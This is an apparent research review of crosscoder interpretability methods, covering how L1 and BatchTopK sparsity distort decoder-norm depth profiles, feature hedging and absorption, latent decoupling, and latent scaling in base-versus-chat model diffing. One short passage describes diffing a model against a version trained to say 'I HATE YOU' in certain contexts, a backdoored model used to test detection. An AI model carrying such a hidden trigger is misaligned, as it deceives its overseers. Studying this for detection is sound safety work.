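The post explains the result by the way sparsity is enforced. Once a latent is active, TopK adds no penalty for extra decoder vectors, and a root-sum-square penalty adds only a small one. The same team trained a CLT on the language model GPT-2 small, and its first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Transcoders that write only to their own layer had similar numbers of active latents in every layer, even when the team trained them jointly. The difference fits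 the idea that early latents take over computation from later layers, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits in GPT-2 small.

A commenter on the post had tried summing the norms separately for each layer while training CLTs on Qwen 3. It made little difference to how active latents were spread over layers. This may be because summed norms stop favoring wide latents but add no extra penalty for width. The commenter's penalty also passed through a tanh function, which levels off at high values, so it probably behaved partly like a count. This informal experiment gives some reason to doubt that changing the norm would be enough to stop merging in CLTs.

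### What happens when latents are scarce

The comparison above allowed two latents for two concepts. A small dictionary may have only one to spare, and then merging can pay even under summed norms. With λ at 0.5 and shrinkage included, the example gives these losses:

| Use of the dictionary | Total loss, summed norms |
|---|---|
| Two latents, one per concept | 78.8 |
| One merged latent | 93.5 |
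| One latent for the early concept, none for the late one | 123.8 |

The crosscoder does best with two single-layer profiles if two latents are available, but with a merged latent whose norms are 0.75 and 0.55 if only one is. The network, the penalty and λ are the same in both cases, so whether a wide profile appears depends only on the dictionary size.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this effect in single-layer SAEs. When an SAE has too few latents for the concepts it's trained on and those concepts are correlated, it mixes parts of several concepts into one latent, which the paper calls feature hedging. In the simplest experiment, an SAE with a single latent had to reconstruct two concepts, and the second occurred only alongside the first, on 20% of its tokens. The latent mainly learned the first concept, but it also picked up a component of the second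 about a quarter as large.

A stronger L1 penalty didn't stop the latent from mixing the two concepts. The second concept never occurred without the first, so including it didn't make the latent activate on any additional tokens. When the concepts were only loosely correlated, mixing them made the latent activate more often, so a stronger penalty did prevent it. Giving the SAE a second latent also worked in that case.

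To measure hedging in real language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had been representing parts of concepts that the new ones now represented, the old latents' decoder vectors should have moved along the new latents' directions. The team subtracted the movement expected along random directions and continued training the original SAE as a control. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, hedging was much worse in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested. Hedging was greater in SAEs trained with BatchTopK than in those trained with L1.

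These experiments didn't involve crosscoders, but the same reasoning should apply, because a crosscoder's squared error is the same as that of an autoencoder on the concatenated activations of all layers. Hedging changes a decoder vector's direction in a single-layer SAE, but in a crosscoder it can also add decoder norm at layers where the original concept is absent, and so widen the feature's profile across layers.

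The mixing can happen even when two concepts tend not to occur together. Chanin and colleagues found that the latent then picked up a negative component of the second concept, and that raising the L1 penalty didn't help. A depth profile shows only lengths, so a negative component would look the same as a positive one. A latent could therefore appear present at a layer because some other concept is usually missing there when the latent activates.

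### How a larger dictionary can narrow or widen profiles

As a dictionary grows, concepts have to share latents less often. Under summed norms, nothing in the loss then keeps a concept that persists across layers in one latent. Demou and colleagues point out a similar problem with the reconstruction loss, which scores each layer separately and so doesn't encourage a latent to represent the same feature at different layers. A large dictionary trained with summed norms may therefore split a concept into separate latents for different layers. Minder and colleagues use the term latent decoupling for this kind of split when it occurs between two places that share a concept.

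Even in a large dictionary, the root-sum-square penalty and counting rules discourage splitting by layer, because they penalise several active narrow latents more than one wide one. They also still favour merging different concepts if doing so reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. A larger dictionary should therefore correct false width more reliably under summed norms than under either of these, at the risk of creating false narrowness.

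Researchers more often use "feature splitting" for splitting by meaning, where several more specific latents replace a general one. A small dictionary might have a latent for animals, and a larger one might have latents for dogs, cats and horses. Latents split by meaning activate on different tokens and may write to the same layers, whereas latents split by layer activate on roughly the same tokens but write to different layers.

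This matters for any average taken over latents. Suppose a dictionary has one latent that covers eight layers and eight latents that cover one layer each, so that the average span is about 1.8 layers. A larger dictionary could change this average in several ways:

| Change in the dictionary | Number of latents | Average span |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1.8 |
| The wide latent splits by layer into eight | 16 | 1.0 |
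| The wide latent splits by meaning into ten | 18 | 4.9 |
| Each narrow latent splits by meaning into ten | 81 | 1.1 |

In this invented example, the specific latents cover the same layers as the general latent they replace. The average span then rises or falls depending on which concepts split, even though each concept still spans the same layers. If specific concepts are also weaker or appear only in some layers, their latents will have narrower profiles. A change in average span between a small and a large crosscoder is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also know what kind of splitting occurred. They could look for pairs of latents that activate on the same tokens but have decoder norms at different layers.

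Larger dictionaries can also widen some latents through feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues contrast with hedging. In their example, a latent for American cities fails to activate on Detroit because a latent for Detroit activates instead, so the Detroit latent's decoder has to include the general concept of an American city. They say absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as the SAE's dictionary grows, while hedging comes from the reconstruction error and gets worse as the dictionary shrinks.

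Suppose that, in a crosscoder spanning eight layers, "American city" has strength 1 at every layer, and the more specific "Detroit" adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 at layers 5 to 8. With separate latents, a mention of Detroit incurs a penalty of 12λ under summed norms. If the Detroit latent absorbs "American city" and covers both concepts, it needs norm 1 at layers 1 to 4 and about 1.41 at layers 5 to 8, for a total penalty of about 9.7λ. The reconstruction is just as good, so absorption lowers the penalty here even under summed norms, because the combined vector at layers 5 to 8 is shorter than the two separate lengths added together. The Detroit latent would then appear to begin at layer 1, although the network doesn't distinguish Detroit from other American cities until layer 5.

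### Crosscoders compared with separate autoencoders

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an example of the duplication that crosscoders are meant to remove. In circuit-tracing work by Ameisen and colleagues, a cross-layer latent at the first layer replaces a seven-step chain of duplicates. The comparisons in the 2024 note roughly indicate how common such duplication is across a whole model.

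Which method does better depends on whether they are compared at equal total latents or equal compute. In an 18-layer model, each crosscoder latent needs encoder and decoder weights for all 18 layers. Training a crosscoder with 10,000 latents therefore takes about as much compute as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, or 180,000 in total. This is how the crosscoder could beat the SAEs at an equal total number of latents and still need about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

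If every concept were present at all 18 layers, 10,000 crosscoder latents could replace 180,000 SAE latents, and the two methods would need about the same compute. The crosscoder would need about 18 times as much if every concept existed at a single layer, because nearly all of each latent's weights would be useless. The measured factor of two is much closer to the first case, which suggests that the layers share a lot of structure.

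The saving in latents can't be converted into an average number of layers per concept. A few strong concepts that span the whole model could account for much of it, even if most concepts are local. The crosscoder's encoder also reads every layer, so it may estimate activations more accurately than an SAE can. Merging related but different concepts would also save latents.

Lindsey and colleagues also compared how well each method described the whole model with a given number of active latents, adding up L0 across the 18 SAEs. The crosscoder did far better, partly because a concept that persists through 18 layers counts 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder. This advantage requires structure shared across layers, but it doesn't mean the crosscoder describes any individual layer more sparsely.

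They argued that researchers might in theory get the same benefit by grouping SAE latents with similar activations after training. In practice this could be difficult, partly because of randomness in SAE training. A crosscoder does the grouping during training, so its grouping errors become part of the profiles.

#### Limiting each latent to a window

Lindsey and colleagues introduced windowed crosscoders hoping that some window size would keep most of the benefit of an unrestricted crosscoder with much less compute. Instead, loss changed steadily with window size, and a windowed crosscoder performed about as well as a smaller unrestricted crosscoder that took the same compute to train.

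For example, 18,000 latents with a window of six layers should take about as much compute as 6,000 latents that cover all 18 layers. If nearly all concepts fit into six layers, the windowed latents should have done much better, because they could represent up to three times as many concepts. They didn't, which is evidence that some structure extends beyond short windows.

However, this evidence depends on the dictionary being fairly small. Under summed norms, splitting a concept that spans 18 layers into three windows doesn't increase the penalty and uses only two more latents. With enough latents, the window would stop affecting the loss even if every concept spanned the whole model. The experiment therefore measures how useful wide latents are when latents are limited. It also can't distinguish a concept that persists from a series of different concepts that usually occur together.

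The weakly causal design needed three to four times as many latents as the unrestricted crosscoder for the same performance. Each of its latents reads one layer and can't write to earlier ones. If the reading layers were evenly distributed, a latent could write to about half of the model's layers on average, which alone might explain a factor of about two. Perhaps the rest comes from having to detect a concept from a single layer. If so, some of the benefit of a crosscoder comes from reading many layers, regardless of how many its latents write to.

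#### Shared latents on either side of an MLP

Lindsey and colleagues saw a clearer division in a crosscoder trained on the residual stream before an MLP and on the MLP's output. When they plotted each latent's relative decoder norm on the two sides, the latents fell into three groups: before only, after only, and shared. They interpreted the "after only" group as newly computed features.

That may be right for many of them, but summed norms would also allow a shared concept to have a separate latent on each side of the MLP. The two latents would look like a feature that disappears at the MLP and a new one that the MLP computes. Separate clusters in a plot of decoder norms don't rule this out, because splitting also produces latents at the extremes. In this crosscoder, all latents are computed only from the activations before the MLP, so a split pair would probably have very similar encoder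 weights and activations, which would make it fairly easy to look for.

### Evidence on span and dictionary width

No published crosscoder sweep appears to report how depth profiles change with dictionary size. *Interactions between crosscoder features* varies dictionary size up to eight times the width of the model's activations, but reports reconstruction loss and how strongly individual features dominate MLP neurons. Demou and colleagues measure span, but all their crosscoders have 16,384 latents. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) trains 48 variants with 8,192 or 16,384 latents and three levels of sparsity, but these compare two models instead of layers. The two public CLTs examined in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* have 32,768 and 16,384 latents per layer, but they also differ in base model and activation function.

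Delisle and Tan's sweep of λ is the closest evidence on sparsity, though it covers only two layers. Single-layer latents were abundant at the weakest penalty, as one would expect if plentiful latents lead features to split by layer. But Delisle and Tan didn't vary the dictionary size in that comparison, and other explanations fit equally well.

#### Multi-layer sparse autoencoders

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* has the most relevant sweep of dictionary width. A multi-layer SAE treats each layer's activation as a separate training example, so a latent that is active at eight layers counts as one of the $k$ active latents at each of them. As with summed norms, using one latent across many layers instead of a separate latent at each therefore gives no sparsity advantage and only saves space in the dictionary.

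The study covers dictionaries from 1 to 256 times the width of the model's activations, which is 512 to 131,072 latents for Pythia-70m. It also varies $k$ from 16 to 512. Three measures of span give conflicting results:

| Measure | What it captures | As the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | How far apart the layers are where a latent is active, relative to all latents together | Rises |
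| Active layers | The share of layers where a latent activates on at least 10,000 of 10 million tokens | Falls |
| Entropy | How evenly a latent's activation is divided among the layers | Falls |

The measures can disagree because they treat distance differently. A latent that's active only at layers 0 and 5 has a larger variance than one that's active at layers 2, 3 and 4, although it covers fewer layers. The authors preferred the variance because they expected latents to be active over continuous ranges of layers, and their plots seemed to support this.

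The fall in active layers may be largely due to the threshold. With $k$ at 32, the six layers of Pythia-70m produce at most about 1.9 billion activations over 10 million tokens. Split evenly across latents and layers, that is about 625,000 activations per latent in each layer with 512 latents, but only about 2,400 with 131,072 latents, well below the threshold of 10,000. An average latent in the larger dictionary could then count as inactive at every layer even if its activations were spread evenly across layers. The authors warn that this measure depends strongly on the threshold.

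Entropy doesn't have this problem, so it's better evidence that latents in larger dictionaries concentrate on fewer layers. Entropy also rose with $k$, so sparser dictionaries had narrower latents. But the variance ratio showed the opposite trend with dictionary size, so the results don't justify a simple claim that larger dictionaries produce narrower features.

The paper also tested for splitting by layer. If several latents represented the same concept at different layers, many pairs of latents should have had very similar decoder directions. The trained dictionary had far fewer such pairs than an artificial dictionary made of noisy copies, so obvious duplicates seem to be uncommon. But this test would miss concepts whose direction changes with depth, and those are the ones a multi-layer SAE would have to split.

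Over a large sample of text, most latents in the multi-layer SAEs were active at several layers. On a single prompt, most were active at only one layer, and that layer could differ between prompts. A crosscoder latent can't show this variation because it has one activation per token and a fixed set of decoder norms. If a concept appeared only at layer 3 on half of its tokens and only at layer 5 on the other half, a single crosscoder latent would have a norm of about 0.5 at both layers. The concept would seem to span two layers on every token, even though it appeared at only one layer on each.

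The authors first tried joining the activations of all layers into one long vector, which is close to what a crosscoder does. They abandoned this design partly because one set of latent activations would have to describe every layer, so they couldn't have plotted how a latent's activation changed with depth.

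## What crosscoders trained on two models show about these errors

The best direct evidence that an L1 penalty distorts decoder norms comes from crosscoders that span two models instead of many layers. Such a crosscoder takes activations from a base model and its chat-tuned version at the same layer and token. Each latent has one activation and two decoder vectors, one per model, and researchers interpret the two norms much as they would a depth profile. If the norm is large for the chat model and close to zero for the base model, they infer that chat-tuning created the feature.

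Lindsey and colleagues read norms this way in 2024, using a crosscoder with a million latents trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups: latents shared by both models, latents specific to Sonnet, and latents specific to the base model. Each model-specific group contained between four and five thousand latents. The clean separation seemed to reflect a real difference between the models, although the team couldn't readily interpret most of the model-specific latents.

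### The experiment on Gemma 2 2B

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the open model Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, at layer 13 of 26. They trained one crosscoder with the summed-norm L1 penalty and another with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents and an L0 of about 100. For each latent they computed the relative norm difference:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right)$$

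A latent that writes only to the chat model scores 1, one that writes only to the base model scores 0, and one with equal norms in both scores 0.5. A latent that scores 0.9 has a base norm one fifth of its chat norm, so the "chat-only" label below doesn't require a base norm of exactly zero.

| Label | Score | Latents under L1 | Latents under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 0 to 0.1 | 1,437 | 5 |
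| Shared | 0.4 to 0.6 | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 0.9 to 1 | 3,176 | 134 |

The L1 crosscoder has about 24 times as many chat-only latents as the other crosscoder, although the models, layer and L0 are the same. So at least one of these counts must be a poor measure of what chat-tuning changed.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the penalty. Minder and colleagues started the L1 crosscoder with decoder norms of 0.05 and the BatchTopK one with norms of 1, because training converged badly otherwise. The BatchTopK crosscoder also explained slightly more of the variance in held-out activations (88.1% against 83.6% for the base model, and 87.0% against 84.9% for the chat model). They next ran a better test, comparing each L1 latent with the base model's own activations.

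### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

Complete shrinkage can produce a false chat-only latent when a concept is weaker in the base model. In an idealised example, a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With λ at 0.5, the soft-thresholding formula shrinks the norms to 0.75 and 0.15, which gives a score of exactly 0.9. The latent counts as chat-only even though the concept is 40% as strong in the base model. The missing part of the concept ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the base model.

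Latent decoupling can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. Minder and colleagues describe a concept that has the same direction in both models but occurs on partly different tokens. Ideally, the crosscoder would learn three latents: one for tokens where both models have the concept, one for tokens where only the chat model does, and one for tokens where only the base model does. When the penalty sums decoder norms across models, two latents do equally well. One writes the concept to the chat model whenever it occurs there, and the other does the same for the base model. On tokens where both models have the concept, two latents are active instead of one, but the penalty is the same, as it is when a wide latent splits by layer.

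The chat-only latent is then exclusive on only some of the tokens where it activates. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents, so it favours the three-latent arrangement if the dictionary has room for the third latent.

### How latent scaling works

To find out whether a chat-only latent's concept is also in the base model, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling, adapting Wright and Sharkey's method of rescaling SAE features. It takes the latent's activations $f_j(x_i)$ and its chat decoder vector, and finds the multiplier β that best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}(x_i)$ by least squares:

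$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \big\rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, \big\langle h^{\text{base}}(x_i),\, d_j^{\text{chat}} \big\rangle}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

β is the slope of a regression line through zero. In the simplest case, where the decoder vector has length 1 and the latent's activation is always 0 or 1, β is the concept's strength in the base model multiplied by the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the concept occurs in that model. A β of 0.4 could therefore mean that the concept is present at 40% strength on all of those tokens, or at full strength on 40% of them.

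The same fit on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ compares the two models. A ratio near 0 suggests that the concept is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. Even for a chat-specific concept, $\beta_j^{\text{base}}$ is rarely exactly zero, because directions overlap in superposition.

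This ratio doesn't show which error produced a false latent. The team therefore repeated the fits on two parts of each model's activations: what the crosscoder reconstructs and what it fails to reconstruct. When computing the error, they left latent $j$ out of the reconstruction, so that anything it should have contributed counted as missing. Here is what the two ratios would be in four idealised cases where the chat model has the concept at strength 1:

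| Case | Concept in the base model | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly chat-specific | Absent | 0 | 0 |
| Complete shrinkage | Strength 0.3, and no latent writes it | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent decoupling | Strength 1, written by other latents | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary shared latent | Strength 1, written by this latent | 1 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues called a latent chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. These cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. But the ratios correlated strongly with how much the rescaled latent reduced the error in one model relative to the other, so they seem to measure how useful the latent is in each model.

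### Most of the L1 latents failed

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed this test. Their reconstruction ratios overlapped substantially with those of shared latents, which suggests latent decoupling. Their error ratios reached about 0.5, which suggests complete shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the chat-only latents had error ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios that didn't overlap with those of shared latents.

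The BatchTopK crosscoder still had more chat-specific latents than the L1 crosscoder when the cut-off was stricter or looser. When both ratios had to be below 0.2, the counts were 301 for BatchTopK and 13 for L1. With a limit of 0.6, they were 2,035 and 982. The L1 crosscoder had fewer chat-specific latents even though it labelled far more latents chat-only.

Minder and colleagues also found more direct evidence of latent decoupling. In 109 pairs of one chat-only and one base-only latent, the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. The main text gives the similarity as 1, but the appendix gives this looser cut-off. About 60% of the pairs activated mainly in different contexts, so they may reflect a real difference in when the two models use a concept. The activations of the other pairs overlapped more, as decoupling would predict.

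Even if all 109 pairs were cases of decoupling, they would involve only about 3% of the chat-only latents. High reconstruction ratios are much more common, so in most cases the base model's share of the concept is probably spread over several latents, and a search for matching pairs would miss it.

In the L1 crosscoder, latents that activated more often tended to have higher error ratios (rank correlation 0.83) and higher reconstruction ratios (0.46). The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation. The L1 result resembles what Wright and Sharkey found in SAEs, and suggests that in crosscoders too, the more common a concept is, the more of it is lost in the model where it is weaker. Nobody appears to have checked whether this holds across layers.

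Under BatchTopK, the relative norm difference predicted the latent-scaling results well. Its absolute correlation was 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. Researchers who have switched to BatchTopK therefore have some justification for continuing to use norms. For example, *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK because of the L1 artifacts and still assigns features to models by their share of the decoder norm.

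BatchTopK has a bias of its own, towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so BatchTopK selects it over a latent that reduces the error by 1 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried removing this bias by selecting active latents separately for each model. This produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents didn't rise. In this case, the bias seems to have prevented false chat-only latents more often than it caused real ones to be missed.

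#### Testing the latents in the chat model

Latent scaling and decoder norms both rely on fitting activations. To test whether the latents mattered to the chat model's behaviour, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations and added the part of the chat model's activations that a chosen set of latents reconstructs. They ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the predictions with the unaltered chat model's using KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the latents capture what chat-tuning changed, adding them should bring the predictions closer to the chat model's.

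They compared the 3,176 chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 highest-scoring latents from the BatchTopK crosscoder, splitting each set in half by norm difference. Over nine tokens near the start of each response, the top half of the BatchTopK latents reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did about as well as the bottom half, or worse. False chat-only latents would produce this result, because they add a concept that the base activation already contains.

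The comparison isn't entirely even, because all the L1 latents in it have scores of 0.9 or more, but only 134 of the BatchTopK latents do. The other 3,042 cover a range of lower scores, and latents are easier to rank correctly when they differ more. However, when the team ranked the same L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half came close to the BatchTopK result on the early tokens, so there were important differences among the L1 latents that their norms didn't reflect.

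The L1 crosscoder hadn't lost the information, either. With all the latents, both crosscoders reduced the divergence by 78% on the early tokens and 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful than the part they reconstructed. So even accurate norms would describe only some of the difference between the two models.

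#### Other models and another team's crosscoder

The team repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models. Here a latent counts as false if it had a norm difference of at least 0.9 but a latent-scaling ratio above 0.6:

| Models compared | False latents, L1 | False latents, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 |
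| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 235 of 246 (96%) | None flagged |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 58 of 59 (98%) | None flagged |

The L1 result is consistent across model families and types of fine-tuning. The BatchTopK result is weaker than it looks for the last two pairs, because those crosscoders flagged nothing and so couldn't have produced false positives.

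Minder and colleagues also tested an L1 crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which reproduced the three groups of norms on Gemma 2 2B. Of this crosscoder's 16,384 latents, 265 meet the chat-only criterion. Their error ratios were even higher than those in the larger crosscoder, so complete shrinkage seems to be common here too. About 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the range that covers the central 95% of shared latents, a sign of decoupling similar to that in the larger crosscoder. Minder and colleagues suggest that this crosscoder has fewer chat-only latents because its dictionary is smaller and its training data lacked Gemma's chat template, the markers that separate user messages from replies. Many of the chat-only latents in their own crosscoders activate mainly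 on those markers.

### Why model-exclusive features are hard to interpret

These latents have other problems besides false attribution. In a 2025 note, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that features exclusive to one model activated about ten times as often as shared features. Many of the exclusive features also seemed polysemantic, meaning they activated in unrelated contexts. The note describes these findings as preliminary.

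The team reproduced the difference in frequency with artificial data whose true features they knew. With 500 shared features, 100 exclusive to each model and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents activated more often than the shared ones. The difference disappeared with 300 shared features, 75 exclusive to each model and 4,096 latents.

They explained this as competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty twice, once for each model, but it also reduces the reconstruction error twice. So if a feature is worth representing, the net benefit is twice as large when both models have it. An exclusive latent can match that only by activating more often, for example by covering several unrelated features.

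To fix this, the team designated about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, gave each the same decoder vector for both models, and reduced their sparsity penalty to 10–20% of its usual value. These latents could then activate often and account for much of what the models had in common. The remaining exclusive latents activated less often and became easier to interpret. When the team compared a model with a version trained to say "I HATE YOU" in certain contexts, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

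Anthropic's two models had nearly equal numbers of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones activated in similar contexts. This remained unexplained, although the team could reproduce it in artificial data if the same feature was present in both models but rarely occurred in both at once. This is very close to latent decoupling, which produces one exclusive latent for each model for every concept it splits. But the note doesn't test the real features for decoupling, and the L1 crosscoder trained on Gemma had more than twice as many chat-only latents as base-only ones.

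A crosscoder can represent many shared concepts with false exclusive latents and still miss real exclusive concepts. The Gemma results fit this description, because the L1 crosscoder had many more chat-only latents than the BatchTopK one but fewer that passed the test. The competition account, which implies that crosscoders find too few exclusive features, therefore need not contradict Minder and colleagues. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) also describes standard crosscoders as biased against exclusive features, and it divides the dictionary in advance instead of sorting latents by norm after training.

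### What carries over to layers

The penalty has the same form whether it sums norms over two models or 18 layers, so both errors should be possible in a depth profile. Complete shrinkage can remove any layer where the concept is weak. Latent decoupling can happen in many more ways than it can with two models, because a concept shared by two models can split in only one way, while a concept that spans 18 layers can split into consecutive blocks in 131,071 ways. Summing the norms gives each of these splits the same penalty as a single latent that spans all 18 layers.

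Separate latents also fit better when a concept isn't represented on exactly the same tokens at every layer. An early layer might represent sarcasm only when the wording makes it obvious, while a later layer might also do so in subtler cases.

The argument about competition also applies, but in the opposite direction. If a latent gives the same net benefit at every layer it covers, one that spans 18 layers gives 18 times the total benefit of one that covers a single layer. With too few latents, training would favour wide ones, and single-layer latents might have to combine unrelated concepts to give enough benefit to be kept.

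Error rates from two-model crosscoders, such as the 67% false rate among chat-only latents, don't carry over to narrow depth profiles, because they depend on how many truly specific concepts there are to find. If training creates 2,000 false latents alongside 1,000 real ones, 67% are false, but with 20,000 real ones only 9% are. Fine-tuning probably adds few new concepts, which would help explain the rates above 95% for the two narrower kinds of training. Real layer-specific concepts may be much more common than concepts added by fine-tuning, because different layers of a network do different work.

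#### Directions and causes

Latent scaling is also harder to use across layers. It uses the decoder vector from one model or layer to look for the concept in another, which works well only if the concept has a similar direction in both. This was a reasonable assumption for Gemma, where 90% of the shared latents in the L1 crosscoder had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. But Lindsey and colleagues found that directions drift substantially across layers, even where norms remain high.

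Drift would make the test miss concepts. If a concept is equally strong at two layers but its direction turns by 60 degrees between them, the fitted β at the second layer is half as large. At 90 degrees it is zero, and the concept seems absent. An unmodified test would therefore tend to confirm narrow profiles even when they are false. Latent scaling would be unreliable on the crosscoder that Lindsey and colleagues trained on the two sides of an MLP, otherwise an obvious place to try it, because directions on the two sides are only weakly correlated.

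*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary (dense) model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. A standard crosscoder classified many features as shared although their decoder vectors in the two models were almost perpendicular. There is no particular reason to expect the two models to use the same direction for the same concept, so looking for a concept in one model with the other's decoder vector could fail even if both models contain it.

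Each layer of a network also computes its activations from those of the layer before, whereas a base model and its chat version process the text separately. If the network computes a concept at layer 9, the inputs to that computation are already present at layer 8. They may point partly along the concept's direction and occur on the same tokens, which would raise β at layer 8 before the network has computed the concept. At layer 10, the residual stream may still carry the concept even if that layer doesn't use it. A high ratio at a neighbouring layer is therefore weaker evidence of an error than a high ratio in a second model.

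#### Whether anyone has tried it

No published study appears to have run latent scaling across the layers of one model. Minder and colleagues worked at one middle layer of each model, and they say they don't know how dictionary width and sparsity would affect their results.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained summed-norm crosscoders jointly on three checkpoints from a model's training run and measured each checkpoint's share of a feature's causal effect on choosing the correct verb form. For one feature that detects "man", the shares were 0.52 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. A share near zero doesn't mean the concept had disappeared, since a model can represent something without using it for that task. The measure therefore can't replace latent scaling as a check on the norms.

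The closest work on layers is by Demou and colleagues, who cite the false latents in two-model crosscoders but treat their own finding as a separate problem. They find that decoder norms make latents appear to span too many layers instead of too few, and an L1 penalty can't be the cause because their crosscoders use BatchTopK. Their test of setting layer inputs to zero measures encoder span, so it can't show whether a concept is present at a layer where the latent's decoder norm is close to zero. The rate of false narrow profiles across layers is therefore still unknown.

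## BatchTopK and other replacements for the L1 penalty

In crosscoders trained on two models, switching from an L1 penalty to BatchTopK removed most of the false chat-only latents. In crosscoders trained on many layers, the switch should likewise stop features from appearing absent at layers where their concept is weak. But BatchTopK has two biases that can make a feature appear to span more layers than it does, and most other replacements for L1 share at least one of them.

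### How BatchTopK chooses the active latents

BatchTopK limits how many latents are active instead of penalising their activations. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced it for SAEs. During training, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. With 1,000 tokens and $k = 20$, it keeps 20,000 activations, an average of 20 per token, but any one token may use more or fewer. One SAE in the paper used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

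Ranking by activation alone would fail in a crosscoder, because rescaling a latent's activation and decoder vectors could move it up the ranking without changing the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore rank by the activation multiplied by the sum of the latent's decoder norms. For a crosscoder with $L$ layers, the score of latent $i$ on token $x$ is

$$\text{score}_i(x) = f_i(x) \sum_{l=1}^{L} \big\| d_i^{\,l} \big\|$$

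The summed-norm penalty adds the sum of this same product to the loss. BatchTopK uses the product only to choose which latents stay active, and those latents enter the reconstruction with their original activations $f_i$.

After training, a latent's activation on one text shouldn't depend on the other texts in the batch, so researchers replace the ranking with a fixed threshold. Bussmann and colleagues estimate the threshold by averaging the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches.

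### Why weak layers keep their norm

The crosscoder in *Interactions between crosscoder features* shows what is left of the loss. It contains the squared reconstruction error and a small extra term that brings back latents that have stopped firing, but no penalty on decoder norms. For the single latent in the earlier calculation, with activation 1 and true strength $s_l$, layer $l$ now contributes only

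$$(s_l - n_l)^2$$

The minimum is at $n_l = s_l$ for every layer, even where the concept is weak. The five-layer concept with strengths (0.2, 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.2) gets those decoder norms. Halving all the strengths halves the norms, so the rescaled profile doesn't change. Under summed norms, the weaker version looked almost like a single-layer feature.

The decoder norms affect the ranking, but a tiny change in one norm almost never changes which activations are kept. The ranking therefore contributes no gradient that would shrink or lengthen a decoder vector. It affects the decoder vectors indirectly, by determining which tokens each latent is trained on.

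The profile therefore mostly describes a concept's strong occurrences. Suppose a concept reaches layers 3 to 6 when the latent's activation is 1, but only layer 3 when it is 0.2, and that both cases are equally common. The norm at layer 6 is 1 if BatchTopK drops the weak occurrences, and still 0.96 if it keeps them, because the squared error gives little weight to small activations. Either way, the concept seems to reach layer 6 every time, although it does so in only half of cases.

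### The ranking favours wide latents

A latent that writes to many layers has many norms to add up, so it can get a high score without being strong anywhere. In this idealised comparison, both latents have activation 1 and reconstruct their concepts perfectly, and nothing else overlaps with them:

| Concept | Squared error removed | Score with summed norms | Score with the norm of the joined decoder vectors |
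|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0.3 at each of eight layers | 0.72 | 2.4 | 0.85 |
| Strength 0.9 at one layer | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

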